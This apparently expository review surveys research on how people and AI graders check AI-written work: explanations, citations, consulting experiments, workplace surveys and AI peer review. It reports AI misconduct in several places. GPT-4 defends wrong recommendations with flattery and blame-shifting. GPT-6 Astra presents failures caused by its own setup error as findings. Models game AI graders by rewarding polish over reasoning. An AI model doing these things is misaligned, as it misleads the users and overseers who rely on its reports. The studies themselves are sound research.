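In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. The crowdworkers judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). They took one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages.

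ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. On those claims, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help and 54% for people who had the passages. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

Although overall scores were similar, readers of explanations scored 8 percentage points higher than readers of passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those rates held for other models, readers of explanations would score higher overall whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84%, compared with 78% for readers of passages. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations more useful on average, but its remaining wrong explanations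 would be no easier to reject.

The people who had no help in this experiment did not see ChatGPT's verdict either, so part of the effect may come from the verdict alone. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 308 adults obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

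Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. It also reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave readers a task closer to document review. An AI system had extracted facts, such as the main finding or the threats to an animal, from three popular articles about conservation. The study's 162 participants checked whether each answer was right, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an explanation from a language model.

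The group with the full article was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the group with the paragraphs and 80.8% for the group with the explanation. These differences were not statistically significant. But the groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers, respectively. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that the groups accepted roughly 26%, 19% and 60% of the wrong answers. The explanation group's overall accuracy was still similar because it accepted nearly every right answer.

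| Experiment | Comparison | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | No help → AI verdict with explanation | 61% → 87% | 51% → 65% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone → answer with explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone → explanation in its favour | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone → full written reasoning | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |
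| Irons and colleagues (implied rates) | Full article → AI explanation | 91% → 98% | 26% → 60% |

In Kim's experiment, wrong answers started out more popular than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The more important difference in the table is that an explanation added little to people's acceptance of wrong answers when they would otherwise have seen only the answer, but more than doubled it when the explanation replaced the article.

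The setup of the last experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. Participants therefore had reason to think they were reading an independent check when they were mostly reading a defence. The implied rates put sensitivity between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without much changing their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

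In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This supports a milder conclusion than the researchers' own, which is that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. The researchers favour explanations that argue both for and against the answer. With these, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. But each rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted is only about as large as its standard error.

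Si and colleagues had already tested two-sided explanations and found a clearer benefit on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, where participants' accuracy rose from 35% with the one-sided explanation to 56%. On claims it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. At those rates, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. In Palod's experiment it was wrong half the time, which gives two-sided explanations an advantage. They could still be worthwhile with a more accurate model if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

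Readers relied on contradictions more than on any other flaw to spot wrong explanations. Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Agreement was 70% for these three and 83% for the others, but the three concerned different questions, so something else about them may have mattered. Among Si's participants who rejected a wrong explanation, about 41% pointed to a self-contradiction. This makes it more worrying that training made the model's wrong arguments more consistent in the RLHF study by Wen and colleagues.

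More recent models can also argue persuasively for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for them. However, the model's only task was to persuade, which makes this a harsher test than asking it for an ordinary explanation.

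### Attached sources

Sources can help people who read them but also reassure people who don't. In Kim's experiment, links alone helped, raising agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and cutting agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. When the links came with an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%.

The benefit is surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right more often on the questions that Theta got wrong (37% against 24%), but most still gave the wrong answer. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

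Those links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested randomly chosen citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, they added zero, one or five citations to a commercial chatbot's answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked them trusted the answers less, though checking may have lowered their trust or distrust may have led them to check.

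*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a larger test of the same weakness. Participants rated answers to seven search tasks, and in three of the seven, chosen at random, one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Across 5,495 ratings, the bad links had no detectable effect on trust or willingness to share the answer. A visible citation therefore seems to make an answer look more reliable to anyone who doesn't follow the link, even when the link is bad.

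In the Irons experiment, readers who were shown three short paragraphs of evidence, with no need to click, accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also rejected more right answers than readers with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out what they needed. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, readers with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of material made no difference.

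Adding an AI explanation to the evidence may make the evidence less useful. When Si and colleagues showed people Wikipedia passages with a wrong AI explanation, they judged correctly 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. That difference could be due to chance. The explanation also saved no time, since people who had both took slightly longer than people who had only the passages.

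People who trust an AI less do not always rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI answer about scientific papers to its evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the AI significantly less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), which also studied answers based on retrieved documents, readers did not always trust better answers more, and some people who felt they knew the topic ignored the explanations altogether. In the Irons experiment, people trusted the explanation no more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the others did.

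Most experiments can't trace these steps because they record only the final decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. By their classification, six examined whether people checked the answer and only two examined whether people doubted it. Records of real use also lack most of this information. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a conversation log contains what users wrote next but little about what they believed or later decided.

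### When readers distrust AI

Confidence can also backfire. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read ten statements and judged whether each was truthful after seeing an invented AI verdict with its confidence level on a slider. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that a statement was a lie. This result limits the claim that confidence persuades, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on wording, since people may need more support to accept an accusation than a trivia answer, and the slider gave no reasons.

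Readers also mark work down when they learn AI wrote it. Parshakov and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, showed people answers to popular questions and told only half of them the source of each one. People preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference shrank when they knew the source. The study did not test whether people could detect errors, and marking down all AI work does not make a reader better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

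Participants in the experiments on wording, explanations and sources knew they were judging a machine's output, so that penalty already applied, but they still accepted many wrong answers. People who receive a report from a colleague may not know that AI drafted it, so their false approval rate could be higher.

Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people working alone declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. When they could ask an AI tool, they almost never declined. In a further experiment, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with no penalty for declining. These stakes did not significantly increase the share who declined.

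General warnings do little to counter this. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task.

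## How professionals check AI drafts at work

Professionals usually know more about their subject than crowdworkers do, and they can lose money or clients when they make mistakes. In 2023 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested how 758 of its junior consultants worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as the first experiment on generative AI in professional services.

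### A wrong first answer

One set of consultants had to choose which of an invented clothing company's three brands it should invest in to increase revenue, using financial data on the brands and interviews with the company's staff. The problem had a right answer, but the researchers had made it complex enough that GPT-4's first attempt would be wrong. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after 30 minutes of training. Taking part counted towards the consultants' bonuses, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

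Of the consultants who worked without AI, 85% found the right answer. Those with GPT-4 did 23% worse, so about 65% of them were right. Even the consultants who had done best on a similar problem beforehand did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

If GPT-4's first answer was always wrong, at most 35% of the consultants accepted it. In most of the crowdworker experiments, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because 15% of the unaided consultants also failed, GPT-4 added about 20 wrong answers per 100 consultants. The comparison with crowdworkers is rough, because the consultants had the evidence in front of them and could ask GPT-4 to try again.

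Many consultants said they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing, and Candelon and colleagues think this probably contributed to the errors. But no group saw GPT-4's answer without its rationale, so the consultants may instead have erred because they did less analysis of their own once they had an answer.

The training included an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a caution against relying on it heavily for such problems. But the trained consultants did considerably worse than those who used GPT-4 without training. The researchers wonder whether training made people overconfident. The training also covered how to write better prompts and included practice with the tool, which may have encouraged people to use it more, so the result does not isolate the effect of the warning. A general caution also doesn't identify which step of an analysis a reviewer should doubt.

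Other consultants used GPT-4 to think up new products and plan their launch, and graders scored their work 40% higher than an unaided group's. However, two of the four scores were for persuasive writing and overall writing skill, so a weak plan could gain marks for its prose. Recommendations on the clothing problem were either right or wrong, but a manager who judged them by how well they read might have seen an improvement there too.

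### When consultants challenged GPT-4

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues later studied the chat logs from the clothing problem in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that they recorded every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They were interested in validation attempts, meaning prompts in which a consultant checked a fact, exposed a flaw or disagreed, according to Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*.

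Published accounts differ on how many consultants the study covered. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both numbers are probably right. The experiment had six groups, two of which used GPT-4 on the clothing problem. If the groups were about equal in size, those two had about 253 of the 758 consultants, close to Stackpole's 244. The 72 would then be the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, as Walsh describes them in one place.

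On that reading, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat. But about 65% of GPT-4's users gave the right answer, so more than half of the right answers must have come from people who did not challenge it. Some of them may have compared its answer with the spreadsheet and rejected it without saying so in the chat. Others may have got a better answer by rewording their question. Chat logs therefore leave out some useful checking, which happens outside the chat.

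When consultants did push back, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, and Walsh describes three stages. It first added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of tactics, including asserting its credibility, restating its logic and talking in a friendly way about working together. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

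Some replies looked like concessions. GPT-4 told consultants that they were correct, or apologised for an error while treating it as minor. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of analysis that nobody had requested. Reviewers have to check this new material too, so challenging the model can leave them with more unchecked work than before.

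Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the paper, says that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The logs cannot establish whether that design caused the model's responses. When a user asks a model to justify its answer, it can supply supporting arguments without any tendency to resist correction. Downes, a critic of the study, similarly argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. He also doubts that the problem had a correct answer, but this objection is weaker because 85% of the consultants who worked alone reached the answer that the researchers considered right.

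Researchers would also have to challenge GPT-4 when it was right to know whether its defences were misleading. A reviewer can learn something from a model that gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones, even if it often defends both, but not from one that defends both equally, however good its arguments sound. The researchers chose the clothing problem to produce a wrong answer, so it can't show which is true of GPT-4.

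A chat log also cannot show what a consultant finally believed. Steven Randazzo told Walsh that people are persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. Testing this would require matching each conversation to the answer the consultant submitted. Even then, consultants who challenged GPT-4 may have been more careful or more confused than those who did not, so a difference in their results would not show that its replies changed anyone's mind.

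The findings may not carry over to newer models, because how a model responds when challenged can change from one release to the next. The comparison of two Llama releases showed that later training alone can reduce agreement with users' false beliefs about tenfold. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is sensible however a model responds. They also recommend training employees to recognise persuasive tactics, but the BCG experiment did not test that, and the training it did give participants seems to have made matters worse.

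### Hand grading at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, and it had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

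Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is not a pass, because a manager would have rejected the work on each task or sent it back for revision. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

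A reviewer could see some of the failures at a glance. Fable 5.1 crammed so much into one chart that it was unclear, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. But GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that was much harder to see. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to suspect the setup.

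*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round that Epoch ran in November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis but fell short on work that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results.

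An employer therefore can't assume that drafts from a model with top benchmark scores need little checking. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, while much of Epoch's work calls for judgement about what is worth testing or reporting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests another reason in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what AI graders reward, which may differ from what the user wants. This is his impression from using the model, and Epoch's scores alone cannot confirm it.

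A model's results also depend on which tasks the testers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, although they found it weak at software engineering. A small set of tasks also makes averages unstable. With 11 tasks, as in Epoch's October round, scoring 20% instead of 80% on one task lowers a model's average by more than 5 points.

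Epoch measured the quality of the work, not how often reviewers miss its faults. Its graders knew the tasks well, had a list of requirements and were looking for problems. A colleague who receives the same report an hour before a meeting has none of these advantages. Epoch has also begun using AI for basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. These charts now warrant less checking, but reviewers may be more likely to miss the occasional bad one, just as people miss rare targets more often in visual searches.

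### The "workslop" survey

Surveys cover far more workplaces than these experiments, but they depend on what people notice and remember. In 2025, Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, introduced the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review*. Willison (2025) quotes their definition of it as AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Workslop shifts effort from the sender to the recipient, who has to interpret, correct or redo it.

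That August and September, the researchers surveyed 1,150 self-described desk workers in the US, giving them the definition of workslop but not the term. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% said they had received such work in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. Of the respondents who used AI in their jobs, 18% admitted passing on poor or unhelpful AI output.

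The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a large organisation. If the monthly figure applies to each affected worker, the annual total fits an employer with about 10,000 staff, 40% of them affected. The estimate relies on people's memory of how long they spent on bad documents. It also leaves out any time that AI saved elsewhere and any damage from flawed work that someone accepted.

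BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they believe their staff use AI badly. Its survey could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want a comparison with work people wrote themselves. Axios points out that employees were producing poor memos and slides long before AI, so without that comparison the survey can't show how much of the wasted time is new.

Recipients also can't always tell whether AI wrote a document. The 40% figure may be too high because people who dislike AI blame it for a colleague's own bad writing, or too low because others don't suspect AI at all. About half of the respondents regarded colleagues who sent workslop as less creative, capable and reliable, so senders have good reason not to mention that they used AI.

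The survey also gives little idea of how often polish hides failed reasoning, because it counts only reports that recipients recognized as workslop. It would miss a flawed report that the recipient believed and acted on.

### When people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. The question came after several others about AI mistakes, which may have encouraged people to say that they check. Google sells AI products, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer.

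Checking looks much rarer in other surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. In another, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified it. These results can all be true, because someone who checks one answer in five checks "at least sometimes" but also relies on unchecked output and does not verify it regularly. None of the three figures measures what share of documents people check or how well they check them.

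People check AI work mostly because of what could go wrong. Respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they checked work for clients, important topics and anything that might embarrass them. Those who did not check often said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some had stopped checking after the results proved reliable. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues, in which lack of time limited how critically knowledge workers could think about AI output.

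Checking AI drafts less after a good record can be sensible, as in Lijo's account of a reviewer who weighs checking time against the consequences of a missed error. But the record includes only the errors that someone found. A consultant who has accepted 50 AI summaries without a complaint may have received 50 good ones, or 45 good ones and five with mistakes nobody noticed. A consultant who relies on that experience would trust the AI equally in both cases.

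The most worrying habit is checking only when something looks wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question said they checked output that looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they already knew. The researchers warn that people with this habit may skip checking when the only errors are hard to detect. Confident wording could make this worse, since it made readers in the earlier experiments object less often.

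Ryser and colleagues found a similar reliance on visible faults when they surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across such answers, 18% said they never had, and 14% were not sure. Among those who had, 58% said they recognized the answers mainly by their poor content. Those who said they had never come across a false answer may have received only accurate ones, or may have believed the false ones.

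Two respondents seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they read an example of a false answer. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now felt less able to rely on it. If the researchers had asked about past errors without showing an example, they might have recorded that person as a satisfied user. They recruited respondents through a university, LinkedIn and email, so the survey's percentages may not apply to office workers in general.

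Self-reports can improve while review gets worse. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, reviewers caught 14 flawed drafts before the polish improved and 10 after. They would then report fewer bad drafts in a survey even though they were accepting more of them, and their employer could mistake the drop for better work.

An employer can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having a second person check the same drafts independently. If one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the second reviewer has found half the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the drafts contain about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about 4 remain.

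This estimate will be too low if the same polished passages mislead both reviewers. If there are 10 other errors that neither reviewer could find, the calculation still gives 20 errors when there are 30. The second reviewer is less likely to share the first one's blind spots when working from the original data and sources instead of the finished prose. Opposing lawyers do this when they look up the cases cited in a court filing, and they sometimes find citations that the filing lawyer never checked.

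## How AI reviewers respond to presentation

A second person who checks a draft against its sources needs nearly as much time as the first, while an AI reviewer costs very little. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 reviewed psychology papers for about 30 cents each. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI-26 has already tried AI reviews on a large scale.

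AI reviewers also grade the long reports that AI agents write, and developers can train models on those grades. Experts would grade better, but Ben Avraham and colleagues note that one set of human-written grading criteria for such reports took more than 2,800 hours of expert work. If AI reviewers reward polish, training on their grades could make models' reports more polished without improving their reasoning, as training on the approval of hurried people can.

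*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 160 pairs of research reports of similar length. The best specialised reward model picked the better report in 68% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Seven large language models acting as judges scored between 75% and 92%. However, the answer key also came from AI judges, which used detailed criteria for each question. Human checkers removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. A model could therefore do well on this test while making the same mistakes as the judges that produced the answer key.

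### Fluent reports with flawed reasoning

One source of that answer key was RACE, a scoring method that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DeepResearch Bench*. A language model first decides how much weight a task should give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then writes specific criteria under each heading and uses them to score both the report and a strong reference report. If *S* is a report's weighted total and *R* is the reference's, the final score is

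*S* / (*S* + *R*),

so a report that matches the reference scores 0.5. Du and colleagues added the reference because models that score reports one at a time tend to give them all high marks. RACE is still in use. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used it in September with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

In the earlier experiment by Ben Avraham and colleagues, an AI research agent wrote two versions of each of ten reports from the same sources, one sound and one fluent but flawed. One report addressed how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales the next month. The flaws included false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence. RACE, the AI reviewer, scored the flawed versions only about 9% lower than the sound ones, and it scored some of them higher. On a second metric, which the researchers designed to test reasoning, the flawed versions scored 40.1% lower.

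For the second metric, an agent with web search researches the question before it sees any report. It writes challenging questions and a plan for testing how a report answers each one. For the price cut, a plan might be to find the report's assumption about how strongly customers respond to prices, look up published estimates, and check whether the sales forecast follows. Another agent then carries out the plans. It starts the score at 10 and deducts points for each gap in the logic, unsupported inference or piece of ignored counter-evidence.

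The two percentages are on different scales, which accounts for part of the difference. A sound report that matches the reference has a RACE score of 0.5. If flaws cut its weighted total by 40%, the RACE score falls to 0.375 (0.6/1.6), a drop of only 25%. The weighting shrinks the drop further, because a badly reasoned report can still be readable, complete and on topic. If depth carried 40% of the weight and a 40% fall in the depth score were the only change, the total would fall by 16% and the RACE score by about 9%. So even a judge that detected every flaw could have produced the average drop in this experiment.

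The pairs in which the flawed report won are better evidence that fluency misled the judge, since a lower score for depth can't raise the total. But there were only ten pairs, and random variation in the judge's scores could explain some of these wins. The experiment also can't show why the new metric did better than RACE, because the metric both looks only at reasoning and uses outside evidence. An ordinary AI judge told to assess only the reasoning might have done nearly as well.

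The reason RACE scores fell so little matters less for training, because a model trained on them would be penalized only slightly for bad reasoning as long as its reports stayed readable and complete. Du and colleagues found that RACE scores closely tracked human experts' scores, but this is limited reassurance. Among ordinary reports, the better written may also be the better reasoned, so a judge could agree with experts while relying mostly on the writing.

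Outside evidence clearly helps reviewers detect outdated reports. Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent answer 20 questions about changing situations, once with current information and once with nothing newer than January 2025, almost a year earlier. The average RACE score for comprehensiveness was 50.0 both times. On a checklist that an agent had written after searching the web, the current reports scored 79 and the outdated ones 45. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the US, a report could meet one RACE criterion by giving a deadline for selling the US business, even an expired one. The checklist required the current deadline, 23 January 2026.

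An AI reviewer that only compares claims with their citations has a similar weakness. The same researchers paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones. Every claim cited a page that supported it. For example, the false claim that 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal cited a 2019 study. DeepResearch Bench's citation checker gave a score of about 100% no matter how many of the claims were false. The score from a metric that searched for independent evidence fell almost in proportion as the share of false claims rose. This metric used neutral searches, such as "current inflation rate" rather than "inflation dropped to 2%", so that it would also find evidence against the claim.

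AI peer reviewers can give a paper a higher score when only its presentation changes. Wang and colleagues caution that the increase may reflect clearer writing and doesn't show that a conference would change its decision.

AI scores also differ from human scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), human reviewers gave papers 4.3 on average, while Claude gave 6.1 and GPT gave 7.3. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with the human scores. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. That comparison favours the human reviewers, because conferences base their decisions partly on human scores.

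### Planted errors and missing information

An overall score gives little idea of which flaws a reviewer noticed. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. The tests date from March to June 2026, so the ranking is already old. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6% of planted errors. Human reviewers for the *BMJ* reported 29% of planted errors in the experiment described earlier, though the papers and errors were different.

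Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models often missed different ones. The general-purpose models caught 91 errors between them, and the commercial tools raised the total to 93. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, together they should have missed almost none. All 11 missed the same seven errors, which were omissions Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers.

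An inserted mistake often conflicts with another sentence, a table or something the reviewer already knows, but a deletion can leave every remaining sentence true and consistent. To catch a deletion, the reviewer has to know what the paper should contain and notice what is missing. Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration from one paper, along with a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but none of the systems raised this.

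Models have trouble noticing missing text. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which they did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. A reviewer of real work has no original to compare. Human readers in the experiment on confident wording showed a similar weakness, noticing missing steps far less often than contradictions.

Litvak's test did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the hundreds that matched no planted error were correct. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so some of their advantage may come from commenting more often.

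Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one kind of error on a larger scale by using a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI papers. They graded each contradiction by how closely it was connected to the paper's main claims. Their own AI reviewer, which goes through a paper three times before writing a review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims when it had four attempts, and a smaller share of those in less central points.

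The AI reviewer did much worse on real errors than on planted ones. When Teo and colleagues gave it withdrawn papers, it identified the problem behind the withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar concerns counted. Human raters who examined 50 planted contradictions found that about a third did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text, so planted contradictions may be easier to spot. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewer's designers had machine-learning papers in mind.

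Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured how often an AI checker misses errors and raises false alarms. The checker looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. One GPT-5 reviewer lists possible mistakes, and a second rechecks each one to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They then planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

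| Test | Errors to find | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Planted in psychology papers, partly by deleting text | 71% |
| Teo and colleagues | Planted contradictions in the main claims of AI papers | Over 70% |
| Teo and colleagues | Real errors in withdrawn papers | 16–26% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Planted in AI papers | 60% |

Some of the mistakes the checker caught required outside knowledge. For example, one paper listed a data set as having 30 million pairs of items when it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training. It found 67% of the planted mistakes in mathematics and 56% of those in ordinary text. Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision only on papers in which it had already flagged a potentially serious mistake, so its precision may be lower on other papers.

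Most of the flags are worth an author's time, but a short list of flags is weak evidence that a paper is sound. If a paper had five mistakes of this kind and its author fixed everything the checker found, two would remain on average.

### How much an AI reviewer checks

A reviewer can also miss an error because it didn't check the figures. In Lijo's experiment with company accounts, each brief contained nine figures, and the software measured the AI reviewer's effort by recording every line it looked up to check them. With no lookups, the reviewer caught none of the wrong figures, so nothing in the prose had helped it find them. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with all nine.

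The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contain an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more, it checked all nine lines every time.

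This explains why the reviewer let errors through when its instructions understated the error rate. The stated rate of 3% was below the point at which checking was worthwhile, so the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when its instructions gave the true rate. Under the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later damage.

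Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures got through in 17.5% of briefs with the warning, compared with 22.5% without it. When the instructions did not mention the drafter's record, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewer's ability to find flaws, while warning about it did not.

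Polished writing might also lead a reviewer to skip checks, though this experiment did not test that. An organisation that uses AI reviewers can avoid part of the problem by not telling them the drafter's reputation and by requiring a fixed set of checks.

### What scientists think of AI reviews

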